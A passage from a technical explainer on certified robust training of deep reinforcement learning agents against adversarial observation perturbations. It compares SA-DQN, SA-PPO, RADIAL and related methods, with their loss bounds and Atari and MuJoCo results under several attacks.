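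The constant is this large because the theorem covers the worst case at every step. With γ = 0.99, an episode has the same total weight as 100 undiscounted steps. At each step, the attack can shift at most a share D of the probability from one action to another, and the theorem allows for that shift to change the outcome from the best, 100, to the worst, −100. Multiplying 100 steps by this 200-point difference gives 20,000. In a real task, most wrong actions lose far fewer than 200 points.

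Andam and colleagues also replace the largest distance over all states with the average over the states the policy visits when it is not under attack. This matters most for a DQN, which always takes its top action, so the distance at any state is either 0 or 1. In the original theorem, a single vulnerable state raises the limit to 20,000. In the averaged version, D is the share of visited states in which the attacker can change the action, with early steps counting for more. Even then, the limit is informative only if D is below 1 per cent.

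The theorem is still a useful guide to what training should reduce. If the distance is zero, the attacker can cause no loss, and a smaller distance lowers the bound on the loss. Cutting D from 0.5 to 0.1 leaves the bound far above 200, but it may well reduce the actual loss, which experiments can test. Training replaces α with an adjustable weight, κ. Andam and colleagues note that earlier methods generally avoided the theoretical constants because those constants would put too much weight on robustness and too little on the return. κ has to be small enough that the return still matters, because a policy can minimise the penalty by ignoring what it observes, as the random policy in the ring does.

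### Three ways to measure a changed action

The total variation distance is awkward to use directly in training, and each algorithm needs a different substitute.

With continuous actions, PPO's network outputs μ(s), the centre of a bell curve. The total variation distance between two bell curves is hard to compute in general, so Zhang and colleagues use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The distance is never more than √(KL/2), so a small KL divergence guarantees a small distance. The width of the bell curve does not depend on the state, so only its centre can shift, and the formula becomes short. With one action component and a standard deviation of σ, it is

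KL = (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))² / 2σ².

With several components, these terms are summed. The SA-PPO penalty for a state is the largest value for any allowed ŝ, and training subtracts κ times the total penalty from the objective that PPO maximises. If an attack moves the centre by a fifth of a standard deviation, the KL divergence is 0.02 and the distance is at most 0.1. For this formula to guarantee a distance below 0.01, the shift would have to be less than a fiftieth of a standard deviation.

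Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) also handles continuous actions, but its policy network outputs one exact action, π(s). A second network estimates Q-values, and training adjusts the policy towards actions with higher estimates. Two exact actions that differ at all have a total variation distance of 1, even if the difference is tiny. Zhang and colleagues get round this by imagining that the agent adds a little bell-curve noise to each action. For small changes, the distance is then proportional to how far apart the actions are, so the SA-DDPG penalty is

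max over ŝ in B(s) of ‖π(ŝ) − π(s)‖,

the ordinary straight-line distance. If an attack moves one joint's force by 0.03 and another's by 0.04, the penalty is 0.05. The noise is only needed for the argument, and training can do without it.

For a DQN, the total variation distance jumps from 0 to 1 when the top action changes. It has no slope in between, so gradient-based training cannot reduce it. SA-DQN uses the gap between Q-values instead. Let a* be the action with the highest Q-value at the true state. The penalty is a *hinge*, which stops falling at a fixed floor:

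max{ max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c }.

The inner part is positive if the attacker can make another action look better than a*. Training lowers it until a* leads by a small margin c at every allowed observation, then stops, since there is no reason to keep widening the gap.

In the two-action network of the previous section, the agent prefers A, and the attacker wants to make Q(B) − Q(A) as large as possible. The true maximum is −0.2, but the interval upper bound is 0.2. If c = 0.1, a penalty computed from the true maximum is at its floor of −0.1 and doesn't change the weights. Computed from the interval bound, the penalty is 0.2, so training keeps adjusting the weights to reduce it even though no attack can succeed.

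Those adjustments make the network certifiable. For example, reducing the weight of 2 in Q(A) − Q(B) = 2.5·h1 − 2·h2 to 1.8 raises the interval limit from −0.2 to 0.02, which certifies A. The change also alters the Q-values, which raises the ordinary DQN loss if they were accurate. A penalty computed from certified bounds therefore both removes real weaknesses and favours weights for which the bounds are tight.

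Before SA-DQN, *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fischer, Stalder and colleagues, 2019) treated a DQN's preferred action like the correct label in image classification. It trained two networks, because training a Q-network directly on attacked observations badly damages its play. The Q-network learned in the usual way, while a "student" network learned to imitate its choices and played the game. In the certified version, the training loss used interval bounds to make the student choose the same action across the whole range of allowed inputs. Across the five games tested, the average change per pixel that the student's actions could provably withstand ranged from 1.08 brightness steps in Pong to 2.03 in Freeway. But the student scored only 5.1 in Pong, where an ordinary DQN scored 20.2, and 5,167 in RoadRunner, against 9,407. SA-DQN has no student network and adds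 the penalty to the Q-network's own loss.

### Finding the worst observation during training

All three penalties contain a maximum over every observation the attacker may show, and training must re-estimate this maximum for each state in each batch. Zhang and colleagues estimate it in two ways.

Convex relaxation gives an upper limit on the maximum, so if training makes this limit small, the true maximum must be at least as small. The limit comes from the hybrid bounds described earlier, which would give the exact maximum in the two-action network but are usually too high in a larger one.

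The other way is to search for a bad observation, as an attacker would. SA-DQN uses ordinary PGD for this search. For SA-PPO, a gradient search can't move if it starts at the true observation, because the two actions are identical there and the penalty is at its minimum of zero, where its gradient is also zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore use *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (SGLD), which adds random noise to each gradient step and then brings the observation back within ε. Ten steps were enough for SA-PPO, and SA-DDPG used five. A search can miss the worst observation, so its result is only a lower bound on the true maximum, and a small penalty doesn't prove that the policy is safe.

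Both versions start with a small ε and increase it during training, which lets the agent learn the task first. An agent that faced the full penalty from the start could reduce it most easily by choosing the same action everywhere. SA-PPO raises ε steadily from zero to the target over the first three quarters of training. SA-DDPG trains for a million steps without the penalty, raises ε over the next 500,000 and spends the last 500,000 at the target. SA-DQN trains for 1.5 million steps without the penalty, raises ε over the next 4 million and spends the last 500,000 at the target.

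### Results on simulated robots

Zhang and colleagues tested SA-PPO and SA-DDPG against five attacks: random noise, MAD, RS, a combination of MAD and RS, and a "critic" attack that uses the value estimates from the victim's training. On Hopper and Walker2d, SA-PPO kept the settings that earlier researchers had tuned for ordinary PPO. On Humanoid, SA-PPO and ordinary PPO used the same settings. The table gives the average return without an attack, and then the lowest average under any of the five. Inverted Pendulum is a pole-balancing task, and in Reacher a robot arm has to touch a target.

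| Task | ε | No penalty | Penalty from SGLD | Penalty from convex relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 0.075 | 3,168 / 734 | 3,523 / 1,403 | 3,704 / 1,224 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 0.05 | 4,620 / 914 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 4,487 / 2,076 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 0.075 | 5,271 / 884 | 6,624 / 6,074 | 6,401 / 4,690 |
| Ant, DDPG | 0.2 | 1,487 / 142 | 2,186 / 2,007 | 2,254 / 1,820 |
| Hopper, DDPG | 0.075 | 3,302 / 606 | 3,068 / 1,609 | 3,128 / 1,202 |
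| Inverted Pendulum, DDPG | 0.3 | 1,000 / 92 | 1,000 / 423 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Reacher, DDPG | 1.5 | −4.4 / −27.9 | −5.4 / −12.1 | −5.2 / −12.4 |
| Walker2d, DDPG | 0.05 | 1,870 / 790 | 3,318 / 1,210 | 4,540 / 1,986 |

The penalty raised the attacked return in every task, usually with little or no loss of nominal return. The nominal return also rose on Humanoid, Ant and Walker2d with DDPG. Because results vary a lot between training runs, the researchers trained at least 15 agents per task with PPO and 11 with DDPG. Most SA-PPO agents did better under attack than ordinary PPO agents. The DDPG figures in the table come from the agent with the median attacked return.

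Attacking the agent during training worked much worse. PPO agents that trained with the critic attack on half their steps scored 174 on Hopper, −11 on Walker2d and 234 on Humanoid, even without an attack after training.

SGLD, the version without certified bounds, did better under attack than convex relaxation in six of the eight tasks. The largest gap was on Humanoid, where SGLD scored 6,074 points and convex relaxation 4,690. That gap is too large to be explained by chance variation across the 50 test episodes, though another pair of training runs might give a different one. A plausible reason for the gap is that bounds are looser when the observation has more components, and Humanoid's has 376. With loose bounds, training penalises changes in the action that no attack could cause, and the policy may give up useful reactions to avoid the penalty.

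Unlike SA-RL and PA-AD, none of the five attackers plans ahead over an episode. Andam and colleagues found that SA-RL cut the return of one SA-trained Walker2d policy from 6,129 to about 400.

### Results on Atari, and what the certificate adds

On Atari games the certified version did better. Zhang and colleagues measured these scores without an attack and under a ten-step PGD attack with ε = 1/255:

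| Training | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 21 / −21 | 34 / 0 | 1,308 / 56 | 45,534 / 0 |
| DQN, attacked on half its frames | 10 / −21 | 25 / 0 | 1,126 / 9 | 22,944 / 14 |
| SA-DQN with PGD | 21 / 21 | 34 / 24 | 1,245 / 1,006 | 34,032 / 20,402 |
| SA-DQN with convex relaxation | 21 / 21 | 30 / 30 | 1,235 / 1,232 | 44,638 / 44,732 |
| Action certification rate of the convex version | 100% | 100% | 98.4% | 47.5% |

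Every other method had a certification rate of 0 in every game, even the PGD version with its perfect Pong score. The certified version scores no higher on Pong, but it comes with a proof that no attack within ε, including attacks not yet invented, could have changed any action in the tested episodes. The only evidence that the PGD version is robust is that one attack failed against it.

In the other three games, the certified version also scored higher under attack, and in RoadRunner it scored more than twice as high. A PGD attack with 50 steps did not noticeably reduce its scores. However, its nominal score in Freeway was four points lower, and training took about 50 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 40 for the search-based version and 15 for an ordinary DQN.

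Theorem 5 gives no useful guarantee on the return when the certification rate is just short of 100 per cent. In BankHeist, 1.6 per cent of actions lacked a certificate. If the attacker could change all of them, and if each step counted equally, the averaged version of the theorem would allow a loss of 0.016 × 20,000 = 320, which is more than the largest possible loss of 200. The measured loss was about 3 points out of 1,235, although this is on a different scale because the theorem's figures refer to discounted rewards that the researchers clipped to ±1 for training. In RoadRunner, more than half the actions were uncertified, but the score did not fall measurably. Either the attack could not change many of those actions or the changes did little harm.

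For robots, a certificate limits how far the action can move. The actions of the DDPG policies run from −1 to 1, so a certified range of 2 guarantees nothing. On Hopper, the penalty cut the average certified range per action component from 1.45 to 0.025, just over 1 per cent of the full range. On Humanoid, ordinary PPO had a certified KL limit of 925,140, and SA-PPO reduced it to 3.5. The comparison understates the reduction, because the researchers used the tighter CROWN bounds for the ordinary policies and plain intervals for the ones trained with the penalty. But even the best SA-PPO limit, about 0.1 on Walker2d, guarantees only a total variation distance below 0.22, far above the 0.01 that Theorem 5 requires.

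A tight limit on the action was also a poor guide to the damage. Under the strongest attack, the return of the Hopper policy with the certified range of 0.025 still fell by more than 60 per cent, from 3,128 to 1,202. On Inverted Pendulum, the policy lost no return, although its certified range was 0.79, not much better than the 0.99 of ordinary DDPG. The penalty treats a shift of a given size as equally bad in every state, but a one-legged robot can fall after a small error at the wrong moment, while a balanced pole may tolerate a much larger one.

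## Can the penalty take account of how bad the wrong action would be?

The SA-DQN penalty depends on how close an attacker can come to making another action rank highest, but not on how much worse that action is. The penalty can therefore be as large for a mistake that loses a hundredth of a point as for one that loses the rally. Oikarinen and colleagues designed RADIAL (robust adversarial loss), a training method whose penalty for a DQN also depends on how much worse the other action is. They also made versions for PPO and for asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), which, like PPO, raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage.

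### The combined loss and its two designs

RADIAL trains the network on a weighted average of two losses:

L = κ·L_nom + (1 − κ)·L_adv.

L_nom is the algorithm's ordinary loss, and L_adv is an adversarial loss computed from certified bounds. The weight κ lies between 0 and 1, and κ = 1 gives ordinary training. A larger κ therefore puts less weight on robustness, the opposite of its effect in the SA methods. The bounds come from plain IBP, but any bounding method with usable gradients would work.

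In the first design, L_adv is an upper bound on the ordinary loss under attack. If training makes this bound small, the true loss must be small for every observation within ε. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (Wu and Vorobeychik, 2022) gives the DQN version. For the action the agent took, the loss is the usual squared gap from the target, with a certified bound in place of the Q-value. Every other action adds the squared distance between its Q-value and a certified bound.

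In the two-action network from earlier, Q(A) is 1 with interval bounds of 0.5 and 1.5, and Q(B) is 0.5 with bounds of 0.3 and 0.7. If the agent took A and the target is 1, the loss is 0.5² + 0.2² = 0.29. Training can reduce this loss only by narrowing the two intervals, and would keep narrowing them even if they no longer overlapped. A third action C, with a Q-value of 0.95 and bounds of 0.75 and 1.15, would add 0.2² = 0.04 to the loss, the same as B, although mistakenly choosing C instead of A lowers the Q-value by 0.05 and choosing B lowers it by 0.5.

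The second design penalises the overlap between the bounds of different actions, and gives more weight to overlaps with much worse actions. It worked better for DQN and A3C, and Oikarinen and colleagues used it for their main Atari results.

### Weighting an overlap by the value at stake

Let a be the action the agent took and y any other action. Write L(a) for the certified lower bound on the Q-value of a, and U(y) for the certified upper bound on that of y. The adversarial loss for a state is the sum, over all the other actions, of

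Q_diff × overlap,

where

- Q_diff = max(0, Q(a) − Q(y)) is the value lost by choosing y instead of a
- overlap = max(0, U(y) − L(a) + η)
- η = 0.5 × Q_diff is a safety margin.

For the example network, with A as the action taken, the calculation is:

| | Action B | Action C |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Certified bounds | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.75 to 1.15 |
| Q_diff | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Margin η | 0.25 | 0.025 |
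| Overlap with A, including margin | 0.45 | 0.675 |
| Penalty | 0.225 | 0.034 |

C overlaps with A more than B does, but its penalty is less than a sixth of B's. RADIAL penalises confusion between actions of nearly equal value only lightly, because an attacker gains little by causing it. Removing a given amount of overlap with B also lowers the penalty ten times as much as removing the same amount with C.

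SA-DQN would do the opposite here, because its penalty counts only the action that could beat A by the most. With the same intervals, that action is C, which could beat A by 1.15 − 0.5 = 0.65, while B could beat it by only 0.2. The penalty would therefore train the policy to separate A from C, even though choosing C by mistake would do little harm.

Meeting the margin is harder than certifying A over B. If ε were zero, each pair of bounds would shrink to a single point and the gap between A and B would be 0.5, so the margin of 0.25 is half the largest attainable gap. In this network, intervals certify A over B up to a radius of about 0.07, but the penalty for B is zero only up to about 0.036, half that radius.

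The choice of one half strongly affects the score. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* reports results for RoadRunner policies trained with three margins. With a margin of half of Q_diff, the policy scored 46,224 without an attack. With three quarters, it scored 3,992, and its average was the same under every attack tested, as one would expect if it had stopped reacting to the screen. With one quarter, it scored 14,678. A smaller margin should make the task easier to learn, so this low score suggests unstable training more than an orderly trade-off between robustness and return.

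The DQN in these experiments has a "duelling" architecture, which computes each action's Q-value as the sum of the state's value and the action's advantage. The state's value is the same for all actions, so it cannot change their ranking. RADIAL therefore computes it from the true observation and bounds only the advantages, which avoids penalising changes that have no effect on behaviour.

### What the weight leaves out

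Q_diff is the network's estimate of the loss, calculated as if nobody will attack the agent again. Suppose C takes the agent along the edge of a trap. An undisturbed agent walks safely past, so C keeps its Q-value of 0.95 and the overlap with A keeps its weight of 0.05. But an attacker who can also change the next action may push the agent into the trap. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) raise this objection to methods that rely on certified bounds for Q-values. They argue in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* that an action that looks safe now may lead to states where later attacks do severe damage.

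The estimate can also be wrong. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning* objects that RADIAL treats the action the network currently prefers as the correct one. If the network wrongly ranks B above A and the agent takes B, the penalty pushes A's bounds down and B's up, which reinforces the mistake. The formula avoids part of this problem when the agent takes a random exploratory action, because any action with a higher Q-value than the one taken has a Q_diff of zero.

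RADIAL treats Q_diff as a constant when it computes the gradient, so training can reduce the penalty only by moving the bounds. Otherwise, training could also reduce it by making B look as good as A, which would shrink the weight without changing how much worse B actually is.

The penalty also gives the agent no reason to seek out states where mistakes do little harm. It is part of the network's loss, not the reward, so a high penalty in one state does not lower the Q-values of the actions that lead there. Liang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two routes home. Both avoid every obstacle when there is no attack, but one passes so close to a bomb that a very small deviation is enough to hit it. If the two routes earn the same nominal return, RADIAL has no term that favours the safer one, and at best it makes the agent harder to push off whichever route it has learned.

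This gap may explain why, of the policies Belaire and colleagues compared, the one trained with RADIAL had the lowest share of successful attacks but the largest drop in performance.

### From Q-values to action probabilities

A3C has no Q-values. Its policy network computes a score for each action, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. RADIAL-A3C applies the margin and the overlap to the scores, and weights each overlap by the difference between the two actions' probabilities.

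A difference in probability is a weaker guide to damage than a difference in value. A policy may choose A 95 per cent of the time and C 5 per cent even though their Q-values differ by only 0.05. The weight based on probability is then 0.9, whereas the DQN version would give 0.05.

PPO for robots needs the first design, because continuous actions cannot be listed and their bounds compared in pairs. PPO maximises an objective built from ρA, where A is the advantage of a past action and ρ is the ratio of its new probability to its old one. RADIAL-PPO replaces the new probability with its worst certified value, which is the lowest probability that any observation within ε could give the action if its advantage is positive, and the highest if its advantage is negative. Training on this loss raises the guaranteed minimum probability of good actions and lowers the maximum probability of bad ones.

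Suppose the policy draws a joint's force from a bell curve with its centre at 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the certified bounds allow an attacker to move the centre anywhere between −0.2 and 0.2. Suppose also that the agent applied a force of 0.3 during training.

- If this worked out well, RADIAL-PPO places the centre at −0.2, as far from 0.3 as the bounds allow. The probability density at 0.3 falls to 73 per cent of its unattacked value.
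- If it worked out badly, RADIAL-PPO places the centre at 0.2, and the density rises to 117 per cent.

The advantage has the same role as Q_diff in DQN. The fall to 73 per cent lowers the objective by 0.27 when the advantage is 1, but by only 0.0027 when it is 0.01. The pressure to narrow the bounds during training is therefore greatest where the choice of action made a large difference. In games with few actions, the same construction bounds a probability by combining the highest score for one action with the lowest scores for all the others.

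Andam and colleagues showed in September 2026 what this objective measures. Leaving aside PPO's clip, it is the average advantage of the actions that an attacked policy would choose, taken over the states that the unattacked policy visits. Without an attack this average is zero, by the definition of the advantage. They then proved that

lost return ≤ −(average advantage under attack)/(1 − γ) + [2γ·max|A|/(1 − γ)²] × (average total variation distance).

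RADIAL reduces the first term. The second term is needed because an attacked agent drifts into states it would not otherwise have visited, which the first term does not cover. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) compares training methods and accordingly lists RADIAL among those that do not account for long-term robustness. The second term has the same form as the SA penalty, which is a reason to combine the two methods.

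### Greedy Worst-Case Reward

Oikarinen and colleagues wanted to estimate the worst-case return itself, so that tests of their policies would not depend on one particular attack. Calculating it exactly is infeasible because finding the worst perturbation for a single observation is NP-hard, and the number of possible episodes grows exponentially with their length. If an attacker could force either of two actions at each of 80 steps, there would be about 10²⁴ sequences to check.

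Certified bounds remove the first difficulty. An action can score highest only if its upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound of any action. The actions that pass this test include every action an attacker within ε could cause, and perhaps some that no such attacker could. The lowest return over all sequences of these actions is the Absolute Worst-Case Reward (AWC). If the policy and the environment are deterministic, the true worst-case return cannot be lower than AWC. But the number of sequences still grows exponentially.

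Greedy Worst-Case Reward (GWC) follows a single sequence of actions. At each step, it lists the actions that pass the test and takes the one with the lowest Q-value in the true state, or, for A3C, the lowest probability. The amount of computation grows only linearly with the length of the episode.

In the network with only A and B, the highest lower bound is 0.5 and B's upper bound is 0.7, so B is possible and GWC takes it. Adding C raises the highest lower bound to 0.75, which is above B's upper bound. C now beats B under every allowed observation, so B is no longer possible and GWC takes C. RADIAL's training penalty, which compares each action only with the one taken, would still add 0.225 for the overlap between A and B.

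Oikarinen and colleagues compared GWC with AWC on the opening of Freeway, checking whether the agent could earn its first point within 80 frames. The two measures agreed in every episode at perturbation radii of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 brightness steps. At 1.3 and 1.4 they agreed in 37 of 40 episodes, and in the other three GWC was too high. The action certification rate tracked AWC less closely.

An 80-frame episode with one point at stake is an easy case for a greedy rule. GWC uses the same Q-values as the training penalty, so it too can miss an attack whose first step looks harmless but whose second is fatal. It can also be too low when the bounds are loose. An A3C agent with no robust training scored a perfect 21 on Pong under PGD attack at both 1/255 and 3/255, but its GWC at 1/255 was −21 and none of its actions were certified. A low GWC may therefore reflect the bounds more than the policy.

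### Results on Atari

Oikarinen and colleagues trained every robust policy in this table with ε = 1/255. The attack applies ten-step PGD to every frame, and the scores are averages over 20 episodes.

| Game and policy | No attack | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 3/255 | PGD, 5/255 | GWC, 1/255 | Certified actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist, SA-DQN | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,213 | 1,130 | 1,197 | 97.6% |
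| BankHeist, RADIAL-DQN | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,183 | 1,345 | 98.1% |
| BankHeist, RADIAL-A3C | 1,037 | 975 | 949 | 712 | 852 | 71.8% |
| Freeway, SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.1 | 27.7 | 30.0 | 100% |
| Freeway, RADIAL-DQN | 33.2 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 29.1 | 33.3 | 99.8% |
| Pong, SA-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | −19.8 | 21 | 100% |
| Pong, RADIAL-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 89.4% |
| Pong, RADIAL-A3C | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 75.5% |
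| RoadRunner, SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 | 0 | 60.2% |
| RoadRunner, RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 | 45,770 | 99.4% |
| RoadRunner, RADIAL-A3C | 34,825 | 31,960 | 29,920 | 31,545 | 31,885 | 92.3% |

At the radius used in training, PGD barely lowered either DQN method's scores. RADIAL-DQN scored higher under attack on BankHeist and Freeway because it played better even without an attack, which fits a penalty that ignores harmless reactions. So does its result on Pong, where about a tenth of its actions lacked a certificate but its GWC was 21, meaning it lost no points by taking the worst-looking possible action at each of those steps. However, the comparison with SA-DQN doesn't isolate the effect of the Q_diff weight, because the methods also differ in their margins and in how they compute bounds.

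Beyond the training radius, RADIAL-DQN was well ahead on RoadRunner and, at 5/255, on Pong. However, when Wu and Vorobeychik used a longer, 30-step PGD attack at 5/255, they measured a Pong score of −17.7. Training at a larger radius improves the score under attack but lowers the score without one. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning*, RADIAL-DQN trained on RoadRunner at 5/255 scored 34,826 under PGD at that radius, compared with 23,248 for the version trained at 1/255, but it scored 35,160 instead of 46,224 without an attack. Wu and Vorobeychik attribute the limit to IBP, whose bounds are too loose to be meaningful at large ε.

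Some scores, such as those on Freeway, rose slightly under attack. PGD here is designed only to change the action, and the new action is sometimes better. Oikarinen and colleagues take this as a sign that such attacks are weak.

On BankHeist, training A3C with RADIAL improved its score under attack only at larger radii. Under PGD at 1/255, the undefended agent scored 1,103 and RADIAL-A3C scored 975; at 3/255, they scored 535 and 949. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that the undefended agent is naturally resistant because the network's pooling layers absorb many small changes to the image and A3C's more random training accustoms the agent to occasional odd moves. They left A3C out of the Freeway results because it did not learn the game.

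RADIAL-DQN took 17 hours to train, including the ordinary training that comes first, while SA-DQN took 35 on the same hardware. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning* reran both methods starting from the same trained network, and the robust phase took 12 hours for RADIAL-DQN and 27 for SA-DQN. Plain IBP takes less computation than the tighter relaxation that SA-DQN uses.

### New levels and simulated robots

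ProcGen is a set of video games that generate their levels automatically, so researchers can test an agent on levels it has never seen. Oikarinen and colleagues trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each of three games, then tested them for 1,000 episodes on those levels and 1,000 on the game's full range of levels.

| Game and training | Training levels, no attack | Full range, no attack | Full range, PGD at 5/255 |
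|---|---|---|---|
| FruitBot, PPO | 30.2 | 26.1 | 8.5 |
| FruitBot, RADIAL-PPO | 28.0 | 26.1 | 25.8 |
| CoinRun, PPO | 8.3 | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| CoinRun, RADIAL-PPO | 7.1 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Jumper, PPO | 8.7 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Jumper, RADIAL-PPO | 6.6 | 3.9 | 3.6 |

RADIAL lowered scores without an attack on the training levels in all three games, by nearly a quarter on Jumper. Across the full range of levels, that reduction almost disappeared, and the attack did no measurable harm on FruitBot and CoinRun. The benefit on Jumper was small because neither agent had learned to play unfamiliar levels well.

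Oikarinen and colleagues reject the name "certified defense" because no proof covers the levels that the tests did not include. They add that words such as "certified" and "robustness" can sound very convincing to non-experts, and that relying too much on these methods could do harm. RADIAL addresses small, bounded changes to the observation, not changes to the environment itself.

On MuJoCo robots, the researchers trained all agents for about 4.1 million steps and attacked them with MAD. They trained RADIAL-PPO and SA-PPO with ε = 0.075 on Walker2d and Hopper, and with ε = 0.15 on HalfCheetah.

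| Robot and training | No attack | ε = 0.075 | ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, PPO | 3,635 | 1,283 | 670 |
| Walker2d, SA-PPO | 3,776 | 3,264 | 3,652 |
| Walker2d, RADIAL-PPO | 5,252 | 4,475 | 3,895 |
| Hopper, PPO | 2,741 | 1,524 | 970 |
| Hopper, SA-PPO | 3,585 | 3,165 | 2,248 |
| Hopper, RADIAL-PPO | 3,738 | 3,252 | 2,499 |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 5,566 | 5,179 | 1,484 |
| HalfCheetah, SA-PPO | 4,175 | 4,179 | 4,173 |
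| HalfCheetah, RADIAL-PPO | 4,724 | 4,480 | 4,009 |

RADIAL-PPO had its clearest lead on Walker2d, although at ε = 0.15 its lead over SA-PPO shrank to 243 points, with standard errors of 128 and 203 on the two averages. On Hopper, the robust methods scored similarly under attack. On HalfCheetah, ordinary PPO beat both up to ε = 0.075, and SA-PPO scored highest at 0.15. Because the MAD attack does not plan ahead, these results do not measure how much an attacker that does could lower the scores.

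## Do the penalties hold against stronger attackers, and how heavily should they be weighted?

Most of the results so far come from attacks that look only one step ahead. Liang and colleagues also tested SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN against MinBest and PA-AD, which, unlike MinBest, plans over the whole episode. The table gives average scores at ε = 3/255.

| Game and policy | No attack | PGD | MinBest | PA-AD |
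|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.6 | 18.7 |
| Pong, RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 19.5 | 13.2 |
| BankHeist, SA-DQN | 1,245 | 1,176 | 1,024 | 489 |
| BankHeist, RADIAL-DQN | 1,178 | 1,176 | 928 | 508 |
| Freeway, SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 18.3 | 9.5 |
| Freeway, RADIAL-DQN | 33.1 | 33.2 | 16.4 | 10.8 |
| RoadRunner, SA-DQN | 44,638 | 20,678 | 4,214 | 5,516 |
| RoadRunner, RADIAL-DQN | 44,675 | 38,576 | 8,476 | 1,290 |

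On RoadRunner, RADIAL-DQN keeps 86 per cent of its score under PGD but only 3 per cent under PA-AD. Liang and colleagues attribute such drops to the fragility of the policy itself, which both methods ignore and an attacker that plans ahead can exploit. That explanation fits BankHeist and Freeway, where scores are between a third and a half lower under PA-AD than under MinBest. It fits RoadRunner less well, because MinBest, like PGD, doesn't plan ahead, yet it produces four-fifths of RADIAL-DQN's drop from the PGD score to the PA-AD score and hurts SA-DQN more than PA-AD does. Much of the apparent robustness on RoadRunner therefore comes from PGD being a weak test.

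Oikarinen and colleagues trained all their robust Atari policies at ε = 1/255, and Liang and colleagues followed the original training recipes for both methods. The attacks in the table are therefore three times as large as the changes the penalties covered in training, so a collapse under them is not evidence that the penalty fails at its own radius. Under PA-AD at 1/255, RADIAL-DQN scored 36,310 on RoadRunner and SA-DQN scored 38,432, which is 81 and 86 per cent of their scores without an attack.

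The penalties fail more clearly on Freeway. At 1/255, PA-AD cut SA-DQN's score from 30 to 20.1 and RADIAL-DQN's from 33.1 to 18.5. Zhang and colleagues had certified every action of their own SA-DQN policy on Freeway at this radius, which rules out any loss in the certified episodes. Some of the retrained policy's actions must not have been certifiable, unless the two set-ups differed in some other way. Another network trained with the same penalty may not reach the same certification rate.

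### One theorem behind three penalties

Researchers had noticed that adding the SA penalty to another robust training method usually improves it. To explain why, Andam and colleagues derive a limit on the lost return for each of SA, RADIAL and WocaR. WocaR, a method from Liang and colleagues, favours actions whose value stays high if the attacks continue.

All three limits come from a theorem that Joshua Achiam and colleagues proved in 2017 about the difference in return between any two policies. Here, the two are the agent's policy without an attack and the same policy under the strongest attack, in which the agent chooses its actions in each state after seeing the worst false observation.

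To use the theorem, one picks any function f that gives each state a number, and computes for each step

δ = R(s, a, s′) + γf(s′) − f(s).

The theorem then gives

lost return ≤ −L/(1 − γ) + [2γm/(1 − γ)²] × D.

L and D are both measured in the states that the unattacked policy visits. L is the average δ over the attacked policy's actions minus the average δ over the unattacked policy's actions, and D is the average total variation distance between the two policies. The factor m is the size of the largest average δ over the attacked policy's actions in any state.

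Each choice of f produces one of the penalties:

| Choice of f | Penalty | First term of the limit | Multiplier of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | SA | none | 2 max\|R\| / (1 − γ)² |
| Value of the state without an attack | RADIAL | −(average advantage of the attacked policy's actions) / (1 − γ) | 2γ max\|A\| / (1 − γ)² |
| Minus the worst-case value of the state | WocaR | −(average worst-case advantage of the unattacked policy's actions) / (1 − γ) | 4 max\|R\| / (1 − γ)² |

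When f = 0, δ is the reward. L is then at most a multiple of D, so both terms merge into the SA penalty. When f is the ordinary value function, δ averages to the advantage, which gives the RADIAL objective. The worst-case advantage in the last row is how much better an action is than the attacked policy's average, given that attacks continue afterwards.

The SA term always appears because no choice of f stops the agent from drifting into states it would not visit without an attack. A method that reduces only the first term therefore leaves part of the possible loss uncontrolled.

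The WocaR limit is equivalent to the SA limit, so it gives no independent reason to expect WocaR to help. The lost return equals the average worst-case advantage of the unattacked policy divided by 1 − γ, by a standard identity that Andam and colleagues use in their own proofs. If G is the lost return and B is the SA limit, the WocaR inequality is therefore G ≤ −G + 2B, which simplifies to G ≤ B. Andam and colleagues do give an independent reason elsewhere, in a lower limit on how much the worst-case return changes from one training update to the next. This limit rises when the new policy favours actions with a high worst-case advantage, and falls as D grows.

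The multipliers of D are too large to predict an actual loss, as in Zhang and colleagues' original theorem. The limits can help in choosing which penalties to combine, but experiments are needed to measure how much a combination helps.

### A test with 2,328 attackers

Andam and colleagues trained policies for three MuJoCo robots and attacked each policy with 1,296 versions of PA-AD, 600 of SA-RL and 432 of RS, all with different settings. Earlier studies had used 30, 50 or 216 attackers. The attacks on a single policy took about 1,382 processor-hours.

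The table gives the return without an attack, followed by the return under the most damaging of the three kinds of attack.

| Training | HalfCheetah, ε = 0.15 | Hopper, ε = 0.075 | Walker2d, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
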